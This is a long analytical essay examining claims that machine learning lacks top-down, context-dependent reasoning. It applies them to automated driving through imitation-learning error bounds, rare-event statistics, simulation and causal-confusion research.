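# Top-down, context-dependent reasoning in machine learning, and what its limits mean for autonomous systems

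## The argument that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning

An automated driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in place of a human driver. Engineers usually divide its work into three parts. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed. Waymo (2024), a driverless-taxi company, describes its system in roughly these terms.

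Programmers can write the rules for each part of an autonomous system by hand, or they can use a statistical learner, which is software whose behaviour they fit to examples or through trial and error. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry once relied on many small modules, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, and Waymo has since moved to a few large models. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands and that the companies call capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that Waymo keeps a separate layer on board to verify the paths the learned model proposes. So a claim about the limits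 of "machine learning" may apply to one component of one car but to nearly all the software of another.

Every statistical learner depends on its training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in those examples and the situations the system meets in use. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that moves from a city with one kind of bus to a city with other kinds. The fleet gets worse at detecting buses even though its software hasn't changed.

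Developers try to contain this problem by declaring an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the engineering standard on driving automation. One vocabulary entry for the term gives the example of a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. Under the University of York's guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers should show that the vehicle is safe inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. But a domain covers only the conditions somebody thought to list, so a car can be on a permitted road in permitted weather and still meet something that its training examples did not include.

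### The argument in steps

Cummings flew the F/A-18 for the US Navy before she took a doctorate in systems engineering. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) she recalled that during her three years on that aircraft one person a month died on average, and she put all of it down to problems between pilots and computers. She was a professor at Duke University when she published the article that gave the present debate much of its vocabulary. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning, and that safety-critical systems need such reasoning most when uncertainty can grow very quickly. She does not number her steps, and another reader might divide them differently, but they come to something like this:

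1. A machine-learning system interprets a scene bottom-up. It matches patterns in sensor data to patterns it acquired from a large number of labelled examples.
2. Such matching is brittle. It fails when conditions depart slightly from the examples, and collecting more examples cannot close every gap.
3. People cope with the same conditions because they also reason top-down: they use expectation, context, knowledge and goals to interpret what they see and to fill in what is missing.
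4. Machine learning in its current form has nothing that does this work.
5. Driving, medicine and other safety-critical activities regularly produce situations in which bottom-up processing is not enough.

She concludes that such systems should not operate in safety-critical settings without significant human oversight. She expects no real breakthrough until somebody develops a computational approach that handles context and causes. The article also covers technology readiness levels and hybrids of learned and rule-based software, which are matters of design and licensing. She thinks the hybrids would fail too.

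### Brittleness

Cummings uses "brittleness" to mean an algorithm's failure to adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. Her first example is a speech recognition system that works for a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. That failure is a nuisance on a phone line, but the same weakness in a car's vision system can cause a fatal crash.

Cummings traces the problem to how vision software recognises things. The algorithm breaks a picture down into edges, where light meets dark. From tens of thousands of pictures, it learns that certain clusters of edges go with the label "tiger". The software can then apply a written rule, such as stopping if an animal is in the car's path. When snow covers part of a lane marking, or a branch covers part of a sign, the edges no longer fit the learned pattern and the software doesn't apply the right rule. People can also exploit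 this weakness deliberately. Cummings cites an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision algorithm to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and another in which changing a single pixel produced a wrong label.

The account of edges is slightly imprecise. A modern image network learns its own filters from the data rather than being given a list of edges. Its first layers typically respond to edges, while later ones respond to textures, parts and whole objects. I think her premise still holds, because it requires only that recognition depends on resemblance to the training examples and that changes a person would hardly notice can destroy that resemblance.

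Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples of whatever condition caused the trouble. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it can ever be finished. Each new sensor and each new condition requires more data, and a new model of lidar means retraining the software that combines it with the other sensors. This argument rests on the cost of that work and the number of odd conditions. It would be much weaker if training on some conditions also helped with others that weren't in the training data, which only experiments can settle.

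### Bottom-up and top-down

The distinction between bottom-up and top-down reasoning comes from cognitive science. Bottom-up reasoning builds an interpretation from sensor data. Top-down reasoning uses expectation, context, knowledge and goals to interpret the data and fill in what is missing. People do both at once. A driver on a snowy road sees the snow and the exposed parts of the lane markings (bottom-up) and infers where the covered parts must run (top-down). The inference is almost instant, and Cummings stresses that it does not require tens of thousands of earlier examples.

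Cummings also gives the example of the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three discs, each with a wedge missing, and three V-shaped lines set between them. Most people see two overlapping triangles, although one has no outline and viewers fill it in themselves. According to Cummings, a vision algorithm would learn only that the picture contains three Vs and three circles that each lack a sixth. She added that learning algorithms had so far failed to recognise or create visual illusions.

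These two examples differ in how much room they leave for deliberate thought. People see the Kanizsa triangle involuntarily, even when they know that nobody drew one. A driver looking for a snow-covered lane can think deliberately about the width of the road, the tracks of earlier cars, or how the street looks in summer. The Kanizsa figure also shows that top-down reasoning can be wrong, because expectation supplies an edge that does not exist. Top-down reasoning is a form of guessing, so its accuracy depends on the expectations behind it.

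### From skills to expertise

Cummings adapts a scheme from research on industrial operators to say when a task calls for such guessing. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, set it out in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour is smooth movement that needs no conscious attention, such as riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored procedure, as a cook follows a recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no procedure fits. The person then has to state a goal, form a mental model of how the system works, and try out plans, mentally or in practice, until one works.

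Rasmussen uses a flowmeter on a control panel to show the difference between signals, signs and symbols. An operator who holds the needle at a set point treats the reading as a *signal*, a quantity to correct continuously. An operator who compares the reading with the position of a valve, and knows that this combination means "recalibrate the meter", treats it as a *sign* that triggers a rule. If the reading is still wrong after recalibration, the operator has to treat it as a *symbol* and reason about what is happening in the pipes, and may suspect a leak. The same instrument can be read in all three ways depending on the context, by which Rasmussen means the intentions and expectations of the person who reads it.

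He also cited the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. They told Congress that they had read a gauge in the light of an emergency procedure. The designers had written that procedure for the accidents they anticipated, but this was a different accident, and the operators kept looking for the right procedure when none existed. People do reason from expectation under uncertainty, then, but it sometimes misleads them.

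Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, added a fourth level, expertise, to skills, rules and knowledge, and ordered the resulting SRKE scheme by the uncertainty each level must handle. Expertise comes from using knowledge under widely different conditions, so a pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more of it than one who has flown thousands of hours without a failure. Experts judge quickly and intuitively, without working through every option. The levels have no sharp boundaries. Cummings considered skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. In knowledge-based work, a computer can help to organise and filter data. At the level of expertise, she judged human reasoning superior, with the computer as a teammate.

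### One drive through all four levels

In 2021 Cummings applied the cockpit scheme to driving. Keeping a car between the lines on a clearly marked suburban street counts as skill. The driver sees each small error and corrects it at once, and many cars on sale already do this automatically. Responding to a stop sign leaves somewhat more room for error, because the driver has to recognise which procedure applies and then carry it out, but the procedure itself is fixed.

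At the next junction, leaves hide most of the sign. The driver sees a patch of red and perhaps one corner of an octagon, knows what kind of sign usually stands at such a place, and concludes that this is a stop sign. Reaching that conclusion takes knowledge, after which the ordinary rule applies. Further on, several signs contradict one another. For example, a temporary sign may direct traffic into a street that a permanent sign closes. No rule settles which to follow, so the driver must judge which sign is out of date, how other drivers will interpret the situation, and which mistake would do least harm. These judgments belong to the level of expertise. Most driving takes place well below that level, which is how Cummings explains the impressive demonstrations that companies gave on sunny, well-marked roads.

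However, the scheme classifies ways of solving a problem, so the same problem can fall at different levels for different solvers. Rasmussen noted that the boundary between skill and rule depends on a person's training and attention. A car whose network was trained on thousands of half-hidden stop signs may recognise the one behind the leaves by resemblance alone. A car with a detailed map may not need to see the sign. Waymo describes its maps as a "mental memory" that the car uses alongside its sensors. Either car could stop without reasoning as the driver did, so stopping at a hidden sign is little evidence of top-down reasoning unless the sign is new, absent from the map and unlike anything in the training data.

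The same point weakens Cummings's argument, because stopping is what matters for safety, regardless of how the car does it. She still needs to show that maps and larger training sets fail in some cases, and contradictory signs are better evidence of this than the leaves example.

### Three abilities under one name

"Top-down" covers at least three abilities in these works. The first is filling in what is not seen, as with the buried lane line. The second is choosing what matters for a goal. A driver who wants to turn left watches the oncoming traffic and the people on the crossing, and ignores the shop fronts. Rasmussen's technical use of the term is close to this, since he describes engineers who reason from a machine's purpose to the reasons its parts work as they do. The third is inferring causes and intentions. Cummings writes that deep learning lacks any sense of causality, and she mentions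 a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas whose software could not infer what a reversing truck driver expected the shuttle to do. Rasmussen also observed that people predict one another top-down, from intentions and motives.

Rasmussen and Cummings even differ on whether causal reasoning is bottom-up. In Rasmussen's hierarchy, an engineer explains a *fault* bottom-up, from physical causes, whereas Cummings says bottom-up systems lack causal understanding. The disagreement is partly verbal, since the "bottom" is the physical machine for Rasmussen and raw sensor data for Cummings. Still, it is a reason to doubt that top-down reasoning is a single faculty that a system either has or lacks.

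A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A map can supply a hidden lane line, but it contains nothing about what a truck driver wants. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, chose moves by their value for winning, but it had no missing information to fill in, because every piece in chess is visible. A language model learns by predicting the next word from the words before it, so using context to supply what is missing is close to its basic operation. This doesn't show whether it also represents causes.

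### How far the claim reaches

Cummings wrote about the systems of her time. Most of her examples are image classifiers, and the driving software she describes combines such a classifier with written rules. She often qualifies her claims accordingly, saying that the limits hold "in current formulations" or for the foreseeable future. On that reading, her argument describes one generation of technology, and a later generation could overcome the limits. One of her own examples may already test this. In 2014 she called following a traffic officer's gestures extremely difficult for a driverless car, and in 2026 Waymo presented the same task as one for vision-language models, which take in images and text together. Waymo's account of its own product needs independent testing, but it directly concerns the inference of intentions.

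She has also made the much stronger claim that deep learning can never reason under uncertainty. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, she said this follows because a neural network of any depth only fits mathematical weights to data and can never recognise what does not match those weights. Two years later, in IEEE Spectrum, she extended the criticism to language models, arguing that they cannot cope with missing information or assess whether their own estimates are good enough. In her most recent interview, with Physics Today in September 2026, she focused instead on the unpredictable answers of generative AI and on the remote staff who support every self-driving car.

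Learned systems could fail at top-down reasoning today even if learning from data is not the cause and such a system could still succeed. Cummings's argument from weights does not establish that no such system could succeed. A network does only apply its weights, but what counts as a match depends on what those weights compute, and her argument does not rule out weights that compute something general enough to cover new cases. Whether training finds such weights is a harder question, and she may be right about it.

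Different observations would count against each premise:

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Learned systems interpret scenes only bottom-up | An object's image stays the same while its surroundings or the task change, and the system's interpretation changes correctly |
| Matching is brittle, and more data cannot cure it | As training grows, errors also fall steadily in conditions that the developers kept out of the training data |
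| People cope because they reason top-down | Drivers fail about as often as machines in the same unfamiliar situations, or expectation misleads them as often as it helps |
| Machine learning has no equivalent | In new situations a system acts correctly on a hidden object, a goal or another driver's intention, and acts differently when an experimenter changes only that |
| Safety-critical work regularly demands such reasoning | Vehicles that demonstrably lack it drive long distances in varied conditions, without human help, and crash no more often than people do |

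Any test of the claim that machine learning has no equivalent of top-down reasoning has to be based on a model's actions, because a model can explain a scene sensibly while something else determines how it steers.

The last row is the hardest to test because a driverless fleet's safety depends on more than its software. Waymo reports over 200 million fully autonomous miles, but its cars work in chosen areas, use detailed maps, and can stop to get guidance from remote staff. A fleet like this could have a good safety record because its cars reason well or because they seldom need to. Cummings concluded that such systems need significant human oversight, so a fleet that is safe with remote staff on call could be consistent with that conclusion, depending on how much the staff do.

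## Theory: how errors and uncertainty grow in unfamiliar situations

The uncertainty Cummings describes can grow for at least three separate reasons, and simple mathematics shows how fast it can grow. Other road users become harder to predict with every fraction of a second the system looks ahead. In a system that copies human drivers, one small error can lead to a series of larger ones. There are also so many rare kinds of dangerous situation that a fleet can drive for years without encountering some of them.

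### Uncertainty grows with time

Suppose a sensor measures the position and speed of another car exactly. If that car holds its speed, its position t seconds later is easy to calculate. But its driver may accelerate or brake at any rate up to a, and the car can then end up as much as ½at² ahead of the calculated position or behind it. With a = 4 m/s², which is firm braking but not an emergency stop, the error can reach 2 m each way after one second, 8 m after two and 18 m after three. The range of possible positions is then 36 m long. (It is a little shorter if the car brakes to a standstill, which can happen within three seconds in town but not on a freeway.)

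The vehicle making the prediction also moves while it computes. At 30 m/s (about 67 mph), it travels 3 m in a tenth of a second and 30 m in a full second. Suppose two cars are travelling at this speed when the front one brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops, and the rear one brakes equally hard but starts a second later. The gap between them shrinks by only 2 m in that first second, but by a total of 30 m by the time both have stopped, because the rear car travels for one more second at full speed and then needs the same stopping distance.

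In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe an automatic emergency brake that models the positions, outlines and motion of nearby objects and overrides the driver when a crash is imminent. It can't refer doubtful cases to a person because no person reacts fast enough. Rueß and Burton suggest that the system attach a confidence level to each object's position and motion, and perhaps another to whether it has identified the object correctly or detected one that isn't there.

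Context helps by narrowing the range of likely accelerations. A driver who can see a queue beyond the car in front expects that car to brake. But working this out takes time, and the range of possible positions grows with the square of time. If a vehicle needs to know where another car will be two seconds after it acts, and it spends one extra second reasoning first, it must predict three seconds beyond its last measurement. The reasoning reduces uncertainty about the car's position only if it narrows the range of likely accelerations to less than four ninths of its earlier width (2² divided by 3²). If the reasoning takes a tenth of a second, narrowing the range by about a tenth is enough.

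Fast-growing uncertainty makes top-down reasoning more valuable, as Cummings argues, but it also makes slow reasoning riskier. Designers can reduce this risk by letting a fast controller control the car while a slower model reasons. How long actual driving models take to compute has to be measured.

The formula also covers only what its user thought to include. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three types of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness within a probabilistic model. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that the modeller is aware of. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, often called an "unknown unknown". The paper gives the example of a universe that seems to contain two planets. If the planets are lumpy, calculations that treat them as points will be slightly inaccurate, which is an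 epistemic problem. If there is a third planet that nobody suspected, the calculations will be wrong, which is an ontological problem. Similarly, the ½at² range allows for any driver who brakes or accelerates within the limit, but not for a mattress that falls off the roof of the car.

### Small errors compound

Imitation learning trains a system to copy recorded expert actions. In driving, an example might pair a camera image with the steering angle a human chose. The usual statistical theory assumes that the situations in training and use come independently from the same source. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation learning breaks this assumption, because each action affects what the system sees next. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the camera shows a view that a careful driver's recordings rarely contain.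 The system is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the resulting bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets, and let the task last T steps, with a loss of at most 1 per step. The copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. That mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations, where nothing in the copy's training limits its errors, so it can add a loss of up to T. Multiplying the T chances by the probability ε and the loss T gives an expected extra loss of up to εT².

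With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.0001 × 100² = 1, or one extra mistake per run on average. If each mistake affected only one step, the figure would be εT = 0.01, or one mistake in a hundred runs. At five decisions a second, each run lasts 20 seconds. The bound describes the worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. For the same values, the exact formula for that task gives about 0.5 mistakes per run.

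Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels each situation that the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

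The learner thus gets examples of how to recover. If ε now measures its errors in the situations it reaches itself, the bound becomes uεT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can always recover within a few steps, as is usually possible after a drift within a wide lane, u is a small constant and the bound is of order εT. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.01 for u = 1 and 0.05 for u = 5. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, as a swerve into oncoming traffic might, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to 1. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues cite a proof that in the worst case error grows quadratically even for a learner that can question the expert, so some assumption about recovery is unavoidable.

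DAgger's guarantee also requires that the learner can fit the expert's corrections in all these situations and that the number of training rounds grows roughly in proportion to T. With too few rounds, a further error term remains, so training approaches the 0.01 figure gradually.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, the learner used a small image of the game to steer a kart around a track that floats in space. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because most laps were alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck directly against obstacles, where the expert had never been, and more of the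 expert's data did not help. A learner trained with DAgger could get free because its training included those positions. Both results support Cummings's doubts about collecting more of the same data, but they count against any general claim that data cannot fix brittleness, since data from the missing situations fixed it here.

Such data are harder to collect on a road than in a game. A partly trained car has to make mistakes near other people, and the expert has to say what they would have done in situations the car created. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the learner's actions and the expert's makes it hard for experts to give useful corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand control back, much as a safety driver does in a test vehicle.

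### Later revisions of the bound

Theorists have since revised the quadratic result in both directions. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that plain copying can avoid any penalty for longer tasks if three conditions hold: training must maximise the probability the model gives to the expert's recorded actions, the model must be able to represent the expert's way of acting, and the total reward for a run must have a ceiling that does not rise with its length. If reward can be lost at every step, the bound grows in proportion to T, not T².

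The two results are compatible because the older bound assumes a fixed error rate per step, while the newer one assumes a fixed number of complete demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the run length T rises. Constant factors aside, the gap between copy and expert over a whole run scales as log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, it is about 0.0014, whether each run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

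Driving does not always meet these conditions. A human driver may slow down because of something they remember or expect, and the recording then contains the slowing but not the reason. A system trained to copy the driver may link the slowing to the wrong cue, which is called causal confusion, or it may be unable to represent the driver's behaviour at all. In simulated tasks where the expert had more information than the learner, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that plain copying did much worse on longer runs, while DAgger was affected less. The paper suggests that a mismatch between expert and learner may be a deeper cause of this than a shortage of samples.

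Human drivers also make mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who, with probability η at each step, takes a stray action instead of the intended one, and a learner that wants to perform as well as the expert would without these lapses. If the learner only copies demonstrations, the number it needs grows roughly as (1 − η)^−(T+2), where T is the number of steps. With η = 0.05, that factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200 steps. If the learner can ask the same imperfect expert what to do in the situations it encounters, the amount of data it needs grows at most with T², so doubling the number of steps at most quadruples it. Their experiments used arithmetic and language models, so the size of this effect in driving is unknown.

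Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) raise a more serious objection to the optimistic result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A car can only approximate an expert's steering angle, whereas a language model can match an expert's next word exactly. They prove that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert acts smoothly and the system recovers from disturbances on its own. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two different systems, so the learner can't tell which one it faces, and the control that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. In their simulation, even doing nothing eventually worked better than all the learned policies, because the system's natural stability corrected the error.

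This result applies to simple policies that choose one smooth response to the current state. More varied demonstrations can avoid the problem, and so can policies that plan several actions at once (action chunking). *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case where errors over T steps grow as 2^T for a policy that reacts step by step, with a bound of order (k+1)^(T/k) for one that commits to k actions at a time. Over 20 steps, again ignoring constants, errors grow by a factor of about one million for the step-by-step policy, while the bound for a policy with k = 10 is 121. A policy that acts on delayed observations gets the same benefit.

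Ignoring recent observations limits compounding error, but in traffic it also gives uncertainty about other road users more time to grow. At five decisions a second, a block of ten actions lasts two seconds. If the car carries out the whole block without checking its surroundings, another vehicle may by then be 8 m from its expected position.

### Rare events are many

The problems so far arise within a single drive, but rarity affects the whole training set. If there are 1,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs independently once in 10 million miles on average, the probability that a fleet has not yet met a given kind after M miles is e^(−M/10,000,000). After 10 million miles this is e^−1, or about 37%, so about 368 kinds remain unseen, and the fleet still meets a new kind about every 27,000 miles.

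The next 10 million miles reveal about 233 new kinds, and the 10 million after that only about 85. How soon the supply runs out depends on how rare the surprises are, as the expected numbers show:

| Miles driven | Kinds unseen, if each occurs once in 10 million miles | Kinds unseen, if each occurs once in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 368 | 990 |
| 20 million | 135 | 980 |
| 50 million | 7 | 951 |
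| 200 million | fewer than 1 | 819 |

The last row is close to the distance that Waymo reports. A fleet that has driven that far has encountered all the surprises in the middle column but very few of those in the right-hand one. Nobody knows how real surprises divide between the two columns, and the number of events already seen tells us little about the rarest ones.

A system can also encounter an event once without learning from it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, define the curse of rarity as a situation in which critical events are so rare that most of the available data contain very little information about them. Their argument is based on how neural networks train. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would change the network's weights, and averages the changes. Suppose that only one example in a million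 is safety-critical and that the changes from ordinary examples average to zero overall. In any actual batch, those changes do not cancel exactly, and the remaining noise can obscure the signal from the critical example.

Liu and Feng measure rarity as r = −log₁₀(p), where p is the share of the data that is critical. Under their assumptions, the variance of the average change is at least 10^r times what it would be if the calculation used only the critical examples. If p = 0.000001, then r = 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so training on all the data needs at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision. According to Liu and Feng, methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one, while the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to one.

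As cars become safer, the problem gets harder because they produce fewer critical events to learn from. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng put the average distance between fatal crashes for human drivers at about 100 million miles, so proving a car's safety by driving it also takes a long time.

One response is to train mainly on the critical examples, but someone has to identify them. According to the preprint, crashes alone are not enough, because a network also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash. Most of the recording before a crash may be ordinary driving, which should be left out. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's proposal to run its software silently while people drive and select the moments when the software's choices differ from the driver's, but they found no published details.

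### What simulation adds

Researchers can use simulation to create dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen or hurting anyone. Recorded traffic often leaves out unusual behaviour, so Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, modelled drivers with limited rationality. They used the model to estimate how likely rare events are and to generate new traffic situations.

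A simulator can also use importance sampling, which makes rare events more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a near miss happens in one drive out of a million. Ten million ordinary simulated drives would give about ten examples. If the program makes the near miss a thousand times more likely, 10,000 drives give the same number, and counting each near miss as a thousandth of one recovers the true frequency. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies rare-event methods to a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a drive, and estimates how often it falls below a safe threshold. It uses this kind of measure instead of classifying each action as correct or incorrect, because a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck may have done the right thing.

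Simulation has two main limits. Liu and Feng report that importance sampling becomes very inefficient in complex scenes, so many methods handle only short episodes with few moving objects. The second limit is that a simulator may combine road users and behaviours in ways nobody foresaw, but it can't include a kind of object or behaviour that its designers didn't define. Gansch and Adee regard this ontological uncertainty as the main reason the rarest cases are so hard to validate, and they favour monitoring vehicles in the field and updating them after release.

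### Whether each surprise needs its own lesson

The rare-event calculation treats every kind of surprise as a separate lesson, but a learner that generalises would do much better. If the 1,000 kinds fall into 50 families of 20, and one example teaches the learner to handle the whole family, then each family occurs about 20 times in 10 million miles. The chance of missing a given family is e^−20, or about two in a billion, compared with 37% for a single kind. Liu and Feng's result has a similar weakness, because it assumes that ordinary driving contributes almost nothing to the handling of critical events. This is plausible in the case they give, training simulated cars to behave dangerously, but a network that learns from ordinary traffic how pedestrians move may use that knowledge when one steps out unexpectedly.

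Rare events are a problem for hand-written rules too, because a programmer can't write a specific rule for a surprise that nobody has imagined. Rueß and Burton attribute the unpredictability of an open environment to the task rather than to any particular technique. A broad rule, such as stopping for any solid object in the road, covers many surprises, but only if the sensors detect the object and stopping is the right response. Formal proofs of safety depend on assumptions about the surroundings, and Liu and Feng note that rarity makes those assumptions hard to check too. Of the three mechanisms, only compounding error is an argument against learning in particular, and mainly against learning from a fixed set of recordings.

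People can learn to drive without meeting every surprise in advance. According to Liu and Feng, they typically learn in under a hundred hours. At an average of 40 mph, that is at most 4,000 miles, over which a learner would expect to meet only 0.4 of the 1,000 surprises, or fewer than one. New drivers manage because they already know a lot about objects, weather and other people. Liu and Feng call for machines that combine bottom-up and top-down reasoning in the same way. They see models trained on large amounts of text and images as promising, although the output of these models sometimes includes things that are not there.

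## Theory: whether learning from data can produce causal, goal-driven reasoning

A new driver already knows that pressing the brake pedal turns on the brake light, and that the light does not slow the car. A system that copies recorded driving has to work this out from the recordings, and it can mistake the light for the cause of the braking.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical networks that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A's images show the view through the windshield and also the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both learn to reproduce the driver's braking in the recordings, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the light is on, but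 the light comes on only after the car brakes.

A's rule is nearly always right in training. If the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the light may be off in only the first of thirty pictures, but that is when braking has to begin. Testing A on recordings held back from training wouldn't reveal the fault, because a human does the braking in those too. The extra information made A worse by giving it an easier way to predict the driver, one that stops working once A is driving.

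De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action as an input. In Pong, the network with this input predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. For driving, they cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989, on a measure where lower is better), but it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and 2.9 interventions against 1.3. These figures varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but two other driving projects had also found that history hurt performance. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a system context by giving it more inputs, since a car's recent path is the sort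 of context a driver uses.

De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by testing which inputs the expert responds to. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible answers, because each input either is a cause of the expert's action or isn't. They trained one network to act under any of these answers by hiding random sets of inputs during training. They then ran it with different inputs hidden, recorded the total reward of each run, and used the rewards to estimate which inputs to keep. On two small tasks, a car that must rock its way out of a valley and a one-legged hopping robot, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. In a second version, they asked the expert about situations in which the possible answers disagreed most. This version needed far fewer questions than DAgger on those two tasks but did not work on the Atari games.

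The method depends on inputs that each stand for one thing. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of the valley task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to the expert. They did not try the repair on driving. A later repair, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), needs no trial runs, but its designers specify in advance that the previous action is the misleading input. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the state in which each run begins, and they tested this on two simple simulated systems. In all these cases, a neural network does better once somebody adds an experiment or prior knowledge of what causes what, which plain recordings lack. So the fault lies in learning from passive recordings rather than in learning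 from data generally.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what one observation reveals about another, such as how likely a driver is to be braking if the brake light is on. The second, doing, covers what would happen if somebody intervened, such as by switching the brake light on by hand. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if the past had gone differently, such as whether a pedestrian would have lived if the car had braked a second earlier. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he thinks systems cannot do if they learn only associations.

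An invented drug in Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, shows how far apart the answers can be:

| Question | Level | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the patients who took the drug survived? | Seeing | 74% |
| What share of the patients who did not take it survived? | Seeing | 32% |
| What share would survive if everyone took it? | Doing | 25% |
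| What share would survive if nobody took it? | Doing | 40% |
| Of the untreated patients who died, what share would the drug have saved? | Imagining | 2% |

In this example, a quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Resistant patients who take the drug all survive, while everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant. Most of the people who take the drug are therefore people it helps, so it looks like a good drug for everybody.

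Recordings of human driving have the same weakness as these medical records. People tend to pull out in front of an approaching car when its driver has slowed down or waved them on, so in the recordings the other car nearly always gives way. A system may learn from this that other cars yield when it pulls out. But it has only learned what is seen when people choose to pull out, and before doing so itself, it needs to know whether the approaching car will yield if it does.

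Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. For almost any set of causal mechanisms, even complete data at one level leave some questions at the next level open. "Almost any" means that a set of mechanisms drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

The gaps exist because different mechanisms can produce identical data. In another of their examples, half the patients take a drug, half recover, and recovery is equally common with and without the drug. The drug may do nothing, or a quarter of the patients may need it to recover but happen not to take it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. No amount of observation could tell the two cases apart.

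*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a specially constructed family of systems. A description of fixed length can be enough to answer every question about observations of such a system, however many variables it has, but the length needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. The paper gives this as one reason why training a system to predict what it observes need not make it competent at intervening. The result is a worst case, and nobody has shown that traffic resembles these systems.

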